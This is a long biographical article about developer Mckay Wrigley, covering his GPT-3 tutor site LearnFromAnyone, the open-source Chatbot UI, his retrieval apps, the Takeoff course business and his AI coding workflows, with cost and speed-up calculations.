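# Mckay Wrigley: from Chatbot UI developer to founder of Takeoff

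## Law school, a coding bootcamp and a GPT-3 tutor

Mckay Wrigley is an independent software developer and teacher who works with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Programmers know him mainly for Chatbot UI, an open-source chat application he released in 2023. Its repository on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, had about 33,300 stars, or users' bookmarks, on October 28, 2026, according to Star History's *mckaywrigley/chatbot-ui*. He later founded Takeoff, a business that teaches people to build software with AI. His first public product was LearnFromAnyone, a website he launched in July 2020 where visitors could question a simulated Albert Einstein, Julius Caesar or anyone else they named.

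### Training and first job

The fullest account of how Wrigley came to programming is in the notes to *Learn Anything. From Anyone. AI talk with Mckay Wrigley*, an hour-long podcast interview that the investment firm ARK Invest released on October 6, 2020. He quit law school, enrolled in a coding bootcamp (a short, intensive programming course) and posted about what he was learning on Twitter. After only six months he had a job at Hivewire as a full-stack developer, someone who writes both the pages users see and the server software behind them. He picked up technical skills quickly there, along with some soft skills.

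The Twitter posts helped Wrigley find work and later get early access to GPT-3, the language model on which he built his first product. He also said on the podcast that a person can now build a public reputation in two or three years. All of this comes from Wrigley himself, speaking to an interviewer who plainly liked the product.

### GPT-3 and its API

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and write code because an answer is one likely continuation of a question. A 2020 explainer, *What GPT-3 can do (and what it can’t)*, gives the example that GPT-3 will usually continue "The Declaration of" with "Independence", but occasionally with "the Causes and Necessity of Taking Up Arms", which completes the title of a less famous document.

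The model reads and writes in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. OpenAI, which made GPT-3, assembled roughly half a trillion tokens to train it, from over half a million books, all of Wikipedia and a large part of the rest of the internet. At a trillion calculations a second, the training would have taken ten thousand years.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to tell it what to do. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to collect examples and train a model for each new text task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in the prompt. If the prompt listed some English words with their French equivalents, the model would continue the list. A prompt could also ask for a particular person's style. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Language & Coding Creativity* describes one that asked for a poem about Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism,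 in the style of Pablo Neruda.

Outside developers could use GPT-3 only through an API, a service that let their software send text to the model and get its reply for a fee. OpenAI published its paper on the model in late May 2020 and then opened the API to a private group (Chen and Chokshi, *16 Minutes on the News #37*, Andreessen Horowitz, July 2020). Wrigley had heard rumors of the release and signed up for a key, the code that identifies a developer's program to the API. OpenAI soon gave him access.

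He started by experimenting. In one conversation he published, the model's replies described a wish to write poetry and a need for more processing power to simulate a world in which its favorite poems existed. The 2020 explainer described the exchange as almost too good to be true and added in a footnote that GPT-3 does not have desires.

### How LearnFromAnyone worked

These experiments gave Wrigley the idea for a chatbot that taught in the voice of a real person. He announced the site on Twitter on July 17, 2020, offering lessons on rockets from Elon Musk, writing from Shakespeare and philosophy from Aristotle. According to ARK Invest, the first version went viral within a few hours after he made it.

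A visitor typed in a teacher's name and an opening question or statement. The site combined them into a prompt formatted like a script, with the visitor's words followed by the teacher's name and a colon, and sent it to GPT-3. In a script, a character's line follows their name and a colon, so the most likely continuation was something the teacher might say. The site displayed GPT-3's continuation as the answer, and the visitor could then reply. GPT-3 keeps no memory between calls, so a program like this has to resend the earlier exchange with each new question.

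That limits the length, because the model can handle only so many tokens at once. Other developers hit such limits the same month. Sharif Shameem, who was using GPT-3 to generate web pages, noted in a post collected by AIhub that the code for tables exceeded a limit of 512 tokens.

Wrigley built the site with Python and Flask, a framework for writing web servers; Node, which runs JavaScript on a server; React, a library for building what appears in the browser; and AWS, Amazon's rented computers. OpenAI trained and ran the language model. Makers of this sort of chatbot used to have to find material for each subject, and on the podcast Wrigley discussed how GPT-3 had removed that work. One developer with half a year's schooling and some experience on the job could therefore put up a tutor on every subject at once, though he had correspondingly little control over what it taught.

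### What users found

In *Fun with GPT-3*, the programmer Adam Johnson (2020) asked a simulated Ernest Hemingway to improve a paragraph about Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. The paragraph contained asides explaining that Python was named after Monty Python and Django after a Belgian jazz guitarist. The reply cut both asides, explained Python a little further and kept the point, though it had little of Hemingway's style beyond the plain words. Johnson was impressed with the result, which was his first attempt and not the best of many.

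Johnson's other trials went worse. When he named OpenAI as the teacher and asked what GPT-3 was, the tutor replied that the letters had to do with playing the board game Go and that GPT-3 was the third model to play it. Johnson was struck by how consistent this invented account was. The mistake arose because OpenAI had to collect the training text before GPT-3 existed, when the text could hardly describe the finished model. Wrigley discussed this problem on the podcast, contrasting a model's fixed snapshot of the world with the way people keep learning. Johnson also asked for an explanation of Django's database tools from James Bennett, a Django developer. The reply concerned the right Django, not the film or the guitarist, and mixed explanation with something resembling Python code, but it was far from accurate.

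Johnson suspected that more text in the site's underlying prompt would improve the answers. The programmer maraoz published an interview with a simulated Einstein that used a fuller prompt. Its first sentence presents the text as a transcript and introduces the interviewer as a 31-year-old computer scientist from Argentina. A short biography of Einstein follows. These details give the model more context than a name alone.

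A blogger named Jake, who had no access to the API, spent a few hours on Wrigley's site and held dozens of dialogues there. In *Conversing with Socrates (GPT-3)*, he reports that many of them failed or broke off. He thought the software around the model might be to blame, but he wasn't sure. In one dialogue that interested him, with Socrates, text he had not written appeared between his questions and the philosopher's answers, some of it in parentheses. This happened in none of the other dialogues. A model continuing a script can produce stage directions or notes as readily as dialogue, and the site's software may not have removed them. The site went down before he could try much more.

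Fluency could also hide bad reasoning. In a dialogue reproduced in the 2020 explainer, a user asked a simulated Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, about the future of American politics. The simulated Arendt predicted growing authoritarianism. When the user asked whether there was any upside, she offered the likely collapse of the American middle class within five years. The user asked what was positive about that, and she replied that the newly poor would see one another more as peers and racism would decline. Each reply follows tolerably well from the one before, so a student might take the whole exchange for a considered position. It looks more like the model made a mistake and then generated text to fit it.

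These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have graded the site's answers systematically, but they bear on the largest hope anyone attached to it, that GPT-3 could give every student a private tutor. Brennan Colberg argued this in *GPT-3 ⇒ Post-Scarcity Education* (2020), on the day Wrigley announced the site. Colberg's parents had hired a teacher who took him through two years of high school mathematics in a little over 25 hours, compared with about 350 in a classroom. He thought a GPT-3 tutor would also be available all night, answer in seconds and never make a student feel slow, and that someone only had to connect the model to a website, as Wrigley had done.

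Colberg made his argument conditional on GPT-3 giving adequate explanations and handling any follow-up, and this condition was its weak point. He proposed that a student who disliked an explanation could click for a new one. This helps when an explanation is confusing, but not when it is clear and false, because the student doesn't know the subject well enough to notice the error. When Kevin Lacker, another programmer, tested GPT-3, it correctly named Thomas Jefferson as president of the United States in 1801, but gave William Penn for 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I for 1600. The explainer that reports this test called GPT-3 far from reliable or ready for classrooms. One of Wrigley's stated goals for LearnFromAnyone was to reduce the limits of the model's knowledge.

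### The imitation of Scott Barry Kaufman

In one experiment, Wrigley had GPT-3 write as the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman on how to become more creative. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times on November 24, 2020, that Kaufman called the result "crazy accurate." The paragraph argued that a diverse world gives people more dots to connect, and that those who want to be writers or musicians have to write or make music.

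Kaufman thought less of the imitation after chatting with it. Mind Matters' *Can a Computer Write Your Paper for You Someday Soon?* (2020) reported that the program could not discuss imagination with him, although it dodged the question fairly well. Metz estimated that five out of ten paragraphs in Kaufman's style might be convincing.

Mind Matters attributed the early success to the paragraph being inspirational boilerplate, the kind of thing a popular psychologist might say many times. The outlet belongs to a center that exists partly to defend human exceptionalism, so it had a reason to be unimpressed. Still, the explanation fits both of Kaufman's reactions. General encouragement makes few specific claims, so a single paragraph of it can convince by tone alone, but in a conversation the other person can ask what the words mean.

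### Toxic replies and dependence on OpenAI

Some of the first version's replies were toxic, which the ARK Invest notes attributed to the model's training on the internet. This was a general problem with GPT-3. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* warned of its tendency to produce sexist and racist language, and Metz cited its pairing of Islam with "terrorism". The problem was more awkward on a site like LearnFromAnyone, where offensive replies appeared under the names of real people, who might be alive. Wrigley and his hosts discussed the dangers of AI products and the need for safety precautions.

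The precautions were not entirely Wrigley's choice, because OpenAI decided whether and in what form developers could open GPT-3 products to the public. In the same week, another developer, Paras Chopra, was waiting for OpenAI's approval to launch a GPT-3 search engine with about 2,600 people on its waiting list. Chopra (2020) told them that OpenAI might, for safety reasons, allow access only to users who logged in.

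Wrigley also talked on the podcast about committing fully to a product that runs on another company's API. He depended on OpenAI's rules, its prices and its continuing to offer the model. He also had rivals. Chopra had used the same API to talk to simulated famous people on July 18, one day after Wrigley announced LearnFromAnyone. Anyone with an API key could build the central feature almost immediately, so a lasting business would have needed something more, such as better prompts, checked subject matter or a loyal audience.

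### The company and the gap after 2020

The site went offline soon after its launch. The two bloggers who mentioned the outage in 2020 called it temporary and gave no reason. By October Wrigley was presenting himself as founder and chief executive of LearnFromAnyone, which ARK Invest described as a service still in incubation. His plan had expanded to an AI teacher that would be an expert in any topic and could take on any personality, including the voice. He talked about starting a company during the pandemic, named OpenAI, Tesla and Stripe among the companies that inspired him, and argued for optimism about the times.

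He also appeared on Forward Thinking Founders, a podcast that interviews founders before they have succeeded so that listeners can look back later. His episode, *Mckay Wrigley (LearnFromAnyone) on GPT-3 for Education*, was the show's 300th. The podcast described his product as software for one-on-one learning.

No good source records what became of LearnFromAnyone or what Wrigley did in 2021 and 2022. He reappeared publicly by March 2023 with Chatbot UI. On April 3, Wrigley (2023) posted a demonstration in which he used voice commands and GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to build a web app and put it online. By then he was promoting a new startup, Codewand, and had moved from tutoring to tools for programmers.

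## Chatbot UI and the other open-source apps

Chatbot UI is a web page that looks and works much like ChatGPT, but anyone can download the code and run a copy. When Wrigley released it in March 2023, users needed an API key from OpenAI, which billed the key's owner for every token.

OpenAI had just made such an app much cheaper to use. On March 1 it released an API for ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, an earlier model, the programmer Simon Willison noted the next day in *A simple Python wrapper for the ChatGPT API* (2023). On March 11 Wrigley created Chatbot UI Lite, a bare chat page that other developers could turn into their own chatbots. He created the fuller app, Chatbot UI, nine hours later, according to the timestamps in *Chatbot UI Lite* and the entry for Chatbot UI, both in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. By March 13 Chatbot UI ranked first on GitHub's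 daily list of trending projects in TypeScript, the programming language he used, and it did so again on four more days that month, according to Star History.

Some early forks (users' own copies) of the Chatbot UI repository still contain Wrigley's dated list of updates. In one, GitHub's *Chatbot UI* (2023), the list starts on March 17 with support for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Five more features followed on March 18, including colored code, names for conversations and a box for entering an API key. Search was added on March 19. By March 27, the list had 16 entries, including GPT-4 support, folders, reusable prompts and a way to export conversations.

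Most of these were small pieces of ordinary web programming, but the box for the key was important because it let visitors supply their own keys. Someone could now put a copy online without paying for other people's use. Users could also direct the app to a different server if they couldn't reach OpenAI's. The list of updates doesn't show who wrote each feature, and 48 people have contributed code over the project's life, so people other than Wrigley may have written some of the features.

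### One exchange, step by step

The first version stored the conversation in the browser, on the user's computer. When the user sent a message, the page sent the whole conversation, including the new message, to the app's server, along with the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model. The server forwarded everything to OpenAI with an API key. The page displayed the reply as the model generated it, one token at a time, then saved the complete reply in the browser.

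Like LearnFromAnyone, the page had to resend the earlier messages every time, which makes long conversations expensive. Suppose the first request carries 200 tokens, and each later one carries 200 more than the one before, to cover the last reply and the new question. The tenth request then carries 2,000 tokens, and the ten together carry

200 + 400 + ... + 2,000 = 200 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 200 × 55 = 11,000 tokens.

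If the model had retained the conversation between requests, 2,000 tokens would have been enough. Ten requests carry 11,000 tokens and twenty carry 42,000, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples its cost. OpenAI's price cut reduced the burden. Tokens were a tenth of the price they had been on text-davinci-003, so 11,000 cost as much as 1,100 had before. Users could also lower the token count by starting a new conversation whenever they changed the subject.

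Conversations were stored in the browser, so whoever ran the server needed no database. But users could only see their conversations in that browser on that computer, and had to export them to make a backup. OpenAI still received the full conversation with each request, so storing it in the browser didn't keep it private from the company.

### Version 2.0

In a notice preserved by Ecosyste.ms, Wrigley told users that version 2.0 would launch on January 3, 2024, with a complete overhaul of the code. He warned of several hours of downtime on ChatbotUI.com, the copy he ran himself, and advised people to export their data first. The file that sets up the new database has a timestamp from late on January 8, so the launch slipped by at least five days. On January 13 the project was first on GitHub's trending list for all programming languages.

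The new version moved conversations from the browser to Supabase, a service built on the open-source database Postgres. In the project's introductory file, or README, which appears in the web hosting company Vercel's listing *Chatbot UI*, Wrigley explained that he made the change because browser storage had security problems, held too little, and limited "multi-modal" uses, meaning conversations that include images or other material besides text. He didn't elaborate on the security problems, but any script that runs on a page can generally read what that page has stored in the browser.

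Version 2.0 also worked with models from several companies, and with models running on the user's own computer through a program called Ollama. With a local model, users don't have to send their conversations to an outside company or pay per token. Wrigley now described the project as "AI chat for any model".

Version 2.0 took much more work to install than version 1. For version 1, users downloaded the code, installed the packages it relied on, added a key and started the app. They could also use a single command to run a ready-made image in Docker, a program that runs software packaged with everything it needs. For version 2.0, users had to install Docker and Supabase's command-line tool, start a database, copy its addresses and keys into a settings file and edit a second file by hand before starting the app. Putting it online also required a second repository, a Supabase project and a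 Vercel project.

Users objected in a GitHub discussion titled *Who is version 2 for?*. The person who opened it had run version 1 for colleagues, using the Docker image and a connection to Microsoft's Azure service, and "everything just worked." Version 2 had no image, and its instructions didn't make clear whether several people could safely share one copy. Another user answered that they could, since each person had an account and separate chats. Others already ran Postgres databases and didn't want to maintain a second system. One wrote that the app suited "a rather small group of software developers", not the "everyone" in its slogan.

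A self-described novice in the same thread had installed it without much trouble, and people who found the software easy had less reason to join the discussion. But while a database solved real problems for a shared service, the people who wanted to set one up for their colleagues were among those who found the new version hardest to install.

### Upkeep and the hosted site

Complaints about maintenance had started before version 2.0. In *Chatbot UI*, the GitHub user bygpt said they had made a fork called GPT-UI because the original's author hadn't updated it in two months. The fork is undated, but it has version 1's installation steps and supports a longer-memory version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in June 2023. The original had earlier received 16 updates in eleven days, so a two-month gap would have been noticeable.

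Wrigley responded to the criticism of version 2.0 in a notice at the top of the README. He wrote that he had heard the feedback and was "working hard on a big update", with simpler installation, support for more databases and a better layout on phones. A copy at Vercel from May 2024 already had the notice, and a user in the discussion thanked him for it.

That update doesn't seem to have come. The last recorded change to the repository is from August 3, 2024. The README still contained the promise and a request for sponsors when Ecosyste.ms checked it in May 2025. In April 2026, the SourcePulse directory page *Mckay Wrigley* listed the last update as more than a year old, and Star History showed no changes in the week to October 28, 2026.

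It is less certain whether the hosted site still works. Soon after version 2.0 launched, the README on GitHub had a note to check back later for a hosted version, and Wrigley later added a link to ChatbotUI.com. According to *Chatbot UI*, in the directory There's An AI For That, the site offered more than 80 models. Indexator's *Chatbot UI* estimated its traffic at 13,000 visits a month in July 2026. However, a broken site can still get visits, and no good source confirms that users can still chat there.

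Open WebUI, a similar project, had meanwhile developed much further. It offers chat with local and commercial models, accounts for several users and installation through Docker, roughly what critics of version 2.0 had asked for. According to LearnWithHasan's *Open WebUI*, it had about 148,000 stars on August 7, 2026, and its developers had changed the code within the previous two days. Wrigley has also starred the project.

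### The smaller apps

Wrigley published several other apps around the same time, most of them small enough for another developer to read in an evening. The counts below come from SourcePulse and Wrigley's GitHub profile, mckaywrigley, as of April 2026.

| App | What it does | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| AI Code Translator | Translates code from one programming language to another | 4,200 |
| Paul Graham GPT | Searches Paul Graham's essays and answers questions about them | 2,700 |
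| Clarity AI | Answers questions from web pages | 1,400 |
| Chatbot UI Lite | Provides a basic chat page to build on | 983 |
| AI Brainstore | Answers from saved memories or the web, and saves what it finds | 722 |
| Repo Chat | Answers questions about a GitHub repository | 615 |
| Wait But Why GPT | Searches the blog Wait But Why and answers questions about it | 339 |
| Kindle GPT | Searches a reader's Kindle highlights and answers questions about them | 261 |

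He also made "Let's Chat", a shortcut for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. AI Code Translator, the most popular of the smaller apps, used GPT-4 to translate code, as described in Vercel's *AI Code Translator*.

Clarity AI, which he started in February 2023, copied Perplexity, a search engine that writes out an answer instead of only listing links. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *Clarity AI*, the app took a question, collected relevant pages from Google's results and extracted their text. It then sent the question and the text to OpenAI in one prompt and displayed the answer as it arrived.

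Wrigley wrote that he wanted to show people they could build something like Perplexity without a large, experienced team. He was right about the basic mechanism, but his list of possible improvements shows that the app was far from a dependable product. It scraped Google's results pages, which slowed its answers, because the official search service cost money and limited the number of requests. It could show sources with only one of OpenAI's models, and users couldn't yet run follow-up searches.

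### Paul Graham GPT and retrieval

Wrigley created Paul Graham GPT on March 1, 2023, ten days before Chatbot UI. Paul Graham is a programmer and investor who co-founded the startup accelerator Y Combinator and writes widely read essays. Wrigley credited the essays with persuading him to learn to code three years earlier. The app gave the model passages Graham had written, whereas LearnFromAnyone had given GPT-3 only a teacher's name. It used a method called retrieval, in which the software finds relevant text and includes it in the prompt.

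Wrigley used embeddings for search. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Comparing vectors can therefore find a passage about "raising money" when the question is about "investors", which an ordinary search for matching words would miss. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the model he used, produces 1,536 numbers for each text. Nobody fully understands what the individual numbers mean, as Willison points out, but a program can still compare them.

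The README in Ecosyste.ms' *Paul Graham GPT* sets out the process. A script downloads the essays, cuts them into passages and gets an embedding for each, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It stores these in a Postgres database at Supabase. When a user asks a question, the app gets an embedding for the question too and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b,

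cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a.

As an example with only two numbers per text, suppose the question is (0.6, 0.8), one passage is (0.8, 0.6) and another is (1, 0). Each vector has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and 1² + 0² = 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The first passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the app ranks the first passage higher.

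A user who only wanted to search could read the ranked passages. For the chat, the app put the best passages into a prompt with the question and sent it to GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had just released through its API. Nobody had to train the model on Graham's work.

Retrieval gives the model better material, but the result depends on what the search finds. *AI powered search with OpenAI embeddings*, a walkthrough of Wrigley's code by a developer new to embeddings, quotes the database query. The query returned a set number of the best matches and excluded passages that scored below 0.01, a cutoff so low that it would seldom remove anything. If Graham had never written about a subject, the app could still give the model the nearest passages it had, and the model might build an answer from them. A passage can also mislead if the essay later rejects the view it describes. The search page helped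 because it let users check the passages themselves.

Wrigley wrote that he could have made the parts of the app's page more reusable, but kept nearly all of it in one component for simplicity. That made the code better for teaching than for building a large product on. He used the same method in Wait But Why GPT, Kindle GPT and Repo Chat. The Repo Chat code on GitHub has three short scripts that download a repository, embed its files and answer questions about it.

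### What stars and forks measure

In an April 2023 post, Wrigley called GitHub a kind of AI app store. The comparison partly fits his own projects, since people could browse them, download them for free and see how popular they were. But users usually had to install the software themselves and supply an API key, so they were mostly programmers.

Wrigley's profile showed 33,100 stars and 9,500 forks for Chatbot UI in April 2026. By late October, Chatbot UI had gained only about 200 stars, and its forks had fallen to about 9,400. The eight smaller apps in the table had about 11,200 stars combined, so his reputation on GitHub comes largely from Chatbot UI.

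A star takes one click and doesn't show that the person ever ran the software. People rarely remove their stars, so the total reflects past attention more than present use. Chatbot UI gained about 2,100 stars between May 2025 and October 2026, long after the last recorded change to its code. By the final week, the pace had slowed to 14 stars.

Forks are a better sign of use than stars, because a developer who wants to change an app usually starts by copying it. But many copies are changed little or not at all, and bygpt's had only four sets of changes. Both counts also miss some users. The person who ran version 1 for colleagues could have served a whole office from the Docker image without starring or forking the repository.

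Reuse is better evidence. One developer published llama-server, a package listed by Ecosyste.ms that connects Chatbot UI to LLaMA models on the user's own machine. The GitHub repository *climateqa app*, which judging by its name is probably a question-answering tool about climate, still has the README of Chatbot UI Lite.

The apps' GitHub pages also advertised Wrigley's courses to programmers who came for the free code. By 2025 the pages for Chatbot UI, Paul Graham GPT and Clarity AI all listed JoinTakeoff.com, the site of his teaching business, as their homepage.

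## Takeoff and the teaching of programming with AI

Takeoff sells online courses on building software with AI. Wrigley published a free six-part course on the subject, LangChain 101, in May 2023, two months after he released Chatbot UI. LangChain is an open-source library for connecting language models to documents, search engines and other software, so the course suited people who wanted to build apps like Clarity AI. His later paid courses are mostly about having a model write the code.

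### Courses, prices and size

It's unclear exactly when Takeoff began, but it was in business by summer 2024. On August 24, Wrigley counted 1,056 learners in his paid course on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

According to *jointakeoff.com* (2025), a listing in the AI directory Creati.ai, a Pro subscription starts at $25 a month and includes every course, workshop and update, with discounts for teams and students. The listing describes the free plan inconsistently, as limited previews and some free courses in one place and as unlimited access to everything in another, which would leave little reason to pay. Takeoff may have changed its prices since then.

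The same listing advertises Cursor Course 2.0, and by the fall of 2025 people were reaching the site by searching for "Cursor Course 3.0". *What is Takeoff?*, an undated page on topai.tools, lists other subjects including full-stack development, AI agents, prompt writing and Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The page suggests that a junior engineer could have a web app ready to demonstrate within 12 weeks, but gives no example of anyone who did. It also calls the business MagicLearn, which could be another name for Takeoff or a mistake.

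Takeoff's size is hard to judge. *Takeoff*, an undated listing in the directory Toolbit, gives a community of 15,182 "builders", while *jointakeoff.com* gives more than 20,000. Neither listing defines a builder, and the totals probably include people with free accounts. Creati.ai estimated that the site had 4,200 visits a month from September to November 2025, averaging 83 seconds each. Even if every visit came from a different member, about four in five of the 20,000 would not have visited in a typical month. Traffic estimates for small sites are rough, but it's unlikely that anything close to 20,000 people were paying for lessons and watching them.

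There is no good public record of Takeoff's partners, of how the business has fared in 2026, or of what AgentShare, Wrigley's second venture, does.

### Coding agents and context engineering

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a task. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, contrasts agents with chatbots and with autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. An agent can also run a project's tests and search its documentation.

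Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a login page. The model first outputs a request to open a file. The software around the model opens the file and adds its contents to the prompt. The model then writes an edit, which the software saves, and outputs a request to run the tests. If a test fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. This continues until the model reports that it has finished, which may not be true.

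Context engineering is choosing and arranging the information that a model receives before it starts a task. This matters because, at every step, the model has only its training and the text in its prompt to work from. If the prompt omits the file that defines a user account, the model has to guess what an account looks like. Including the whole project may cause the model to overlook the relevant part, and a large project won't fit at all. The search step in Paul Graham GPT did a simple, automatic form of context engineering by picking a few passages out of all the essays. Wrigley's programming workflows choose and arrange context for code, and they changed as models became able to do more of this themselves.

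### Buildware

In July 2024, Wrigley started publishing the code of Buildware, an experimental tool he made at Takeoff with Tyler Bruno. It takes an issue, a written description of a bug or missing feature, and produces a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone can review before accepting. The user also builds up a "code instruction system" (Wrigley and Bruno, 2024), a store of guidance on how the project's code should look. This addresses a common weakness of models, which can write working code that doesn't follow the project's conventions.

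To run Buildware, a user needed API keys from OpenAI and Anthropic, a Postgres database and a GitHub access token. The token let the program read and change files in chosen repositories and open pull requests there. The setup instructions don't mention running the new code or its tests, so a reviewer might have been the first to find out whether the code worked.

Buildware stayed an experiment. On July 17, 2024, its instructions included a promise of a guide to a more advanced version within "a few days" and a list of coming features, including support for teams and for code on the user's own computer. The last recorded change to the repository is from September 28, and the promises were still there in March 2025. Chatbot UI had been left in much the same state a month before Buildware's last change. Buildware had 567 stars in April 2026, only 20 more than a year before.

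### The project template and the instruction file

Wrigley's project template has been more popular, with about 1,900 stars and 409 forks on the mckaywrigley profile. The fork count understates its use because people can start a project from a GitHub template without forking it. The template is a web app with the common parts already connected. SourceForge's *Mckay's App Template* lists Next.js for the pages and server, a Postgres database hosted by Supabase, Drizzle for reading and writing data, Clerk for user accounts, and Stripe for optional payments. The template also includes an example folder structure and a sample settings file.

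Starting from a ready-made project saves any programmer a day or so of dull setup, and it also helps those working with a model. There are dozens of reasonable ways to build user accounts or store data, and a model without firm instructions may choose one in the first file and another in the fifth. An existing database folder and a consistent style give the model an example to copy. Teachers benefit too, because every student starts with the same files and the same instructions will work for all of them.

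In August 2024, Wrigley demonstrated a workflow that relied on precise instructions. He wrote a single long file explaining how to build a database back end, the part of an app that stores and retrieves information. He gave Cursor the file and the project, and it generated the back-end code by following the instructions.

A back end involves several steps that depend on each other. The code has to connect to the database, define its tables, and provide functions for adding, finding, changing and deleting records. If a column is named "user_id" in one file and "userId" in another, the app may fail. A model of that period could easily skip a step or introduce such a mismatch when given a one-line request to "add a database". The long file specified most of the decisions in advance, so the model mainly had to carry them out.

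The drawback is that somebody has to know enough to write the file. An experienced developer could write it in an afternoon and use it in every later project. A beginner would have to get it from a teacher, which is a good reason to buy a course. But the file would be of limited help once the beginner wanted a different database or something else it didn't cover.

### o1 pro and the XML parser

By December 2024, Wrigley was using o1 pro, a version of OpenAI's o1 model that spent longer reasoning before it answered. It was good at planning changes across many files, but he had to use it through ChatGPT, where it couldn't open or save files on his computer. Copying a dozen files out of a chat reply is slow, and it's easy to paste one into the wrong place.

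His solution was to have the model return every changed file in XML, a text format that puts a named tag before and after each piece of information. An ordinary program can't reliably separate code from explanation in a chat reply, but it can look for a tag. Wrigley wrote a small parser, a program that reads structured text, to do this. The workflow had five steps:

1. The user collects the relevant files into one long prompt.
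2. The user adds the tasks and Wrigley's formatting instructions, then pastes everything into ChatGPT.
3. The model replies with a summary and a block of XML containing the changed files.
4. The user copies the XML into the parser.
5. The parser writes the changes to the project folder.

The formatting instructions, reproduced in GitHub's *o1 XML Parser*, first tell the model that it is an expert software engineer and should use the project's own instructions as a general guide. The user could read the summary to spot a misunderstanding before applying anything.

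The parser couldn't evaluate the code, so it saved bad files along with good ones. Unlike a coding agent, it also didn't run tests and send the errors back to the model, so if the app broke, the user had to start another round.

Other developers adapted the idea. AdrianScott's fork, also called *o1 XML Parser*, added messages showing which files the program was changing. It also prompts the model for paths relative to the project folder, so the model doesn't need the project's location on the user's disk. Its instructions recommend FreepoPrompt for collecting the files, because the usual choice, RepoPrompt, ran only on Macs. Another developer credited Wrigley with the idea for *xmlapply*, a Python tool on PyPI that can create, update or delete files. Its users still had to copy text to and from o1 themselves and "wait however long it takes".

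### One request in December 2024

Wrigley posted the numbers for one such request on December 15, 2024. He gave the model six tasks, and it changed 14 files. The prompt was 64,852 tokens long and the reply was 14,740. The model took 5 minutes and 25 seconds, and he estimated that it saved him two hours.

The prompt was more than four times as long as the reply. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, it was the length of a 49,000-word book, though much of it was presumably existing code. The reply averaged about 1,050 tokens per changed file, including the summary and the tags. Models of the time could easily produce this much text, but keeping 14 files consistent with each other was harder, and the long prompt helped by including the code they had to fit.

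The two hours are Wrigley's own estimate of the time he would otherwise have spent, and he didn't time the same work done by hand. If the tasks would have taken him two hours plus the 5.4 minutes he waited, the speed-up was

125.4 / 5.4 ≈ 23 times.

That counts only the model's time. Somebody also had to choose the files, write out the six tasks, read the changes and try the app. If this took another half hour, the whole job took 35.4 minutes, which would still be a very good result, saving 90 minutes and making the work about 3.5 times faster. The speed-up depends much more on how long the user spends preparing and checking than on whether the model takes five minutes or ten.

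Readers also can't tell from a single successful request how often such requests fail, since a developer who spends an hour repairing a bad reply is less likely to post the token count.

### The "onboard" command

In July 2025, Wrigley shared a command called "onboard" for Claude Code, a coding agent that can open and edit files. The command is a reusable prompt that the user runs with a description of the task. Before starting the task, the agent studies the codebase and records what it has learned in notes, which it can then use to write the code.

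The command works around the agent's lack of memory between sessions. Making the agent explore first also reduces the risk that it will start editing after reading one or two files and write a function that already exists elsewhere. The notes let the user correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix, and the agent can use them in a later session instead of repeating the work.

They also have drawbacks. The agent uses tokens on reading, which is wasteful for a one-line fix. A mistake in the notes can spread to everything the agent writes afterwards, and correct notes become outdated as the code changes.

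Over these eleven months, Wrigley handed more of the context engineering to the model. In August 2024 he wrote out the design. In December he selected the files and moved the text back and forth. By July 2025 the agent could find the files, and he had to describe the task and check what the agent had understood. This made the work easier to start, but checking the notes still takes some programming knowledge, which beginners have the least of.

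It also meant that lessons went out of date quickly. Claude Code users didn't need the XML parser, which was only seven months old. This is probably one reason Takeoff sells a subscription that includes updates, and why the Cursor course reached at least a second version.

### Productivity claims and two studies

Wrigley makes larger claims about what beginners and small firms can do with these tools. He said that software built in about six hours replaced seven paid subscriptions, and that a friend's invoicing app was earning $3,000 a month. Each is a single, self-reported case, and Wrigley has a commercial interest because he sells courses.

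Both claims are plausible. A business may use only a small part of each product it subscribes to, and a simple tool can replace that part. But the six hours cover only building the tools, and the owner then has to keep them running. Suppose the seven subscriptions cost $20 a month each, $140 in total, and the replacements need three hours of repairs and updates a month. The owner saves money only if those hours are worth less than about $47 each. The owner also has no vendor support when customer records disappear. The invoicing app's $3,000 a month is $36,000 a year before any costs, and one success doesn't show how many people built similar apps and earned nothing.

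*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted didn't rise. This is much better evidence than one person's posts because it includes developers who got little out of the tools as well as enthusiasts.

A doubling is far below the 23-fold speed-up in Wrigley's example, but the two are compatible. Suppose writing code takes half of a developer's time and AI makes that half 23 times faster, while planning, reviewing and meetings take as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

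1 / (0.5 + 0.5/23) ≈ 1.9 times.

Even if Wrigley is right about his six tasks, a developer who saved time at that rate every day might only double their output.

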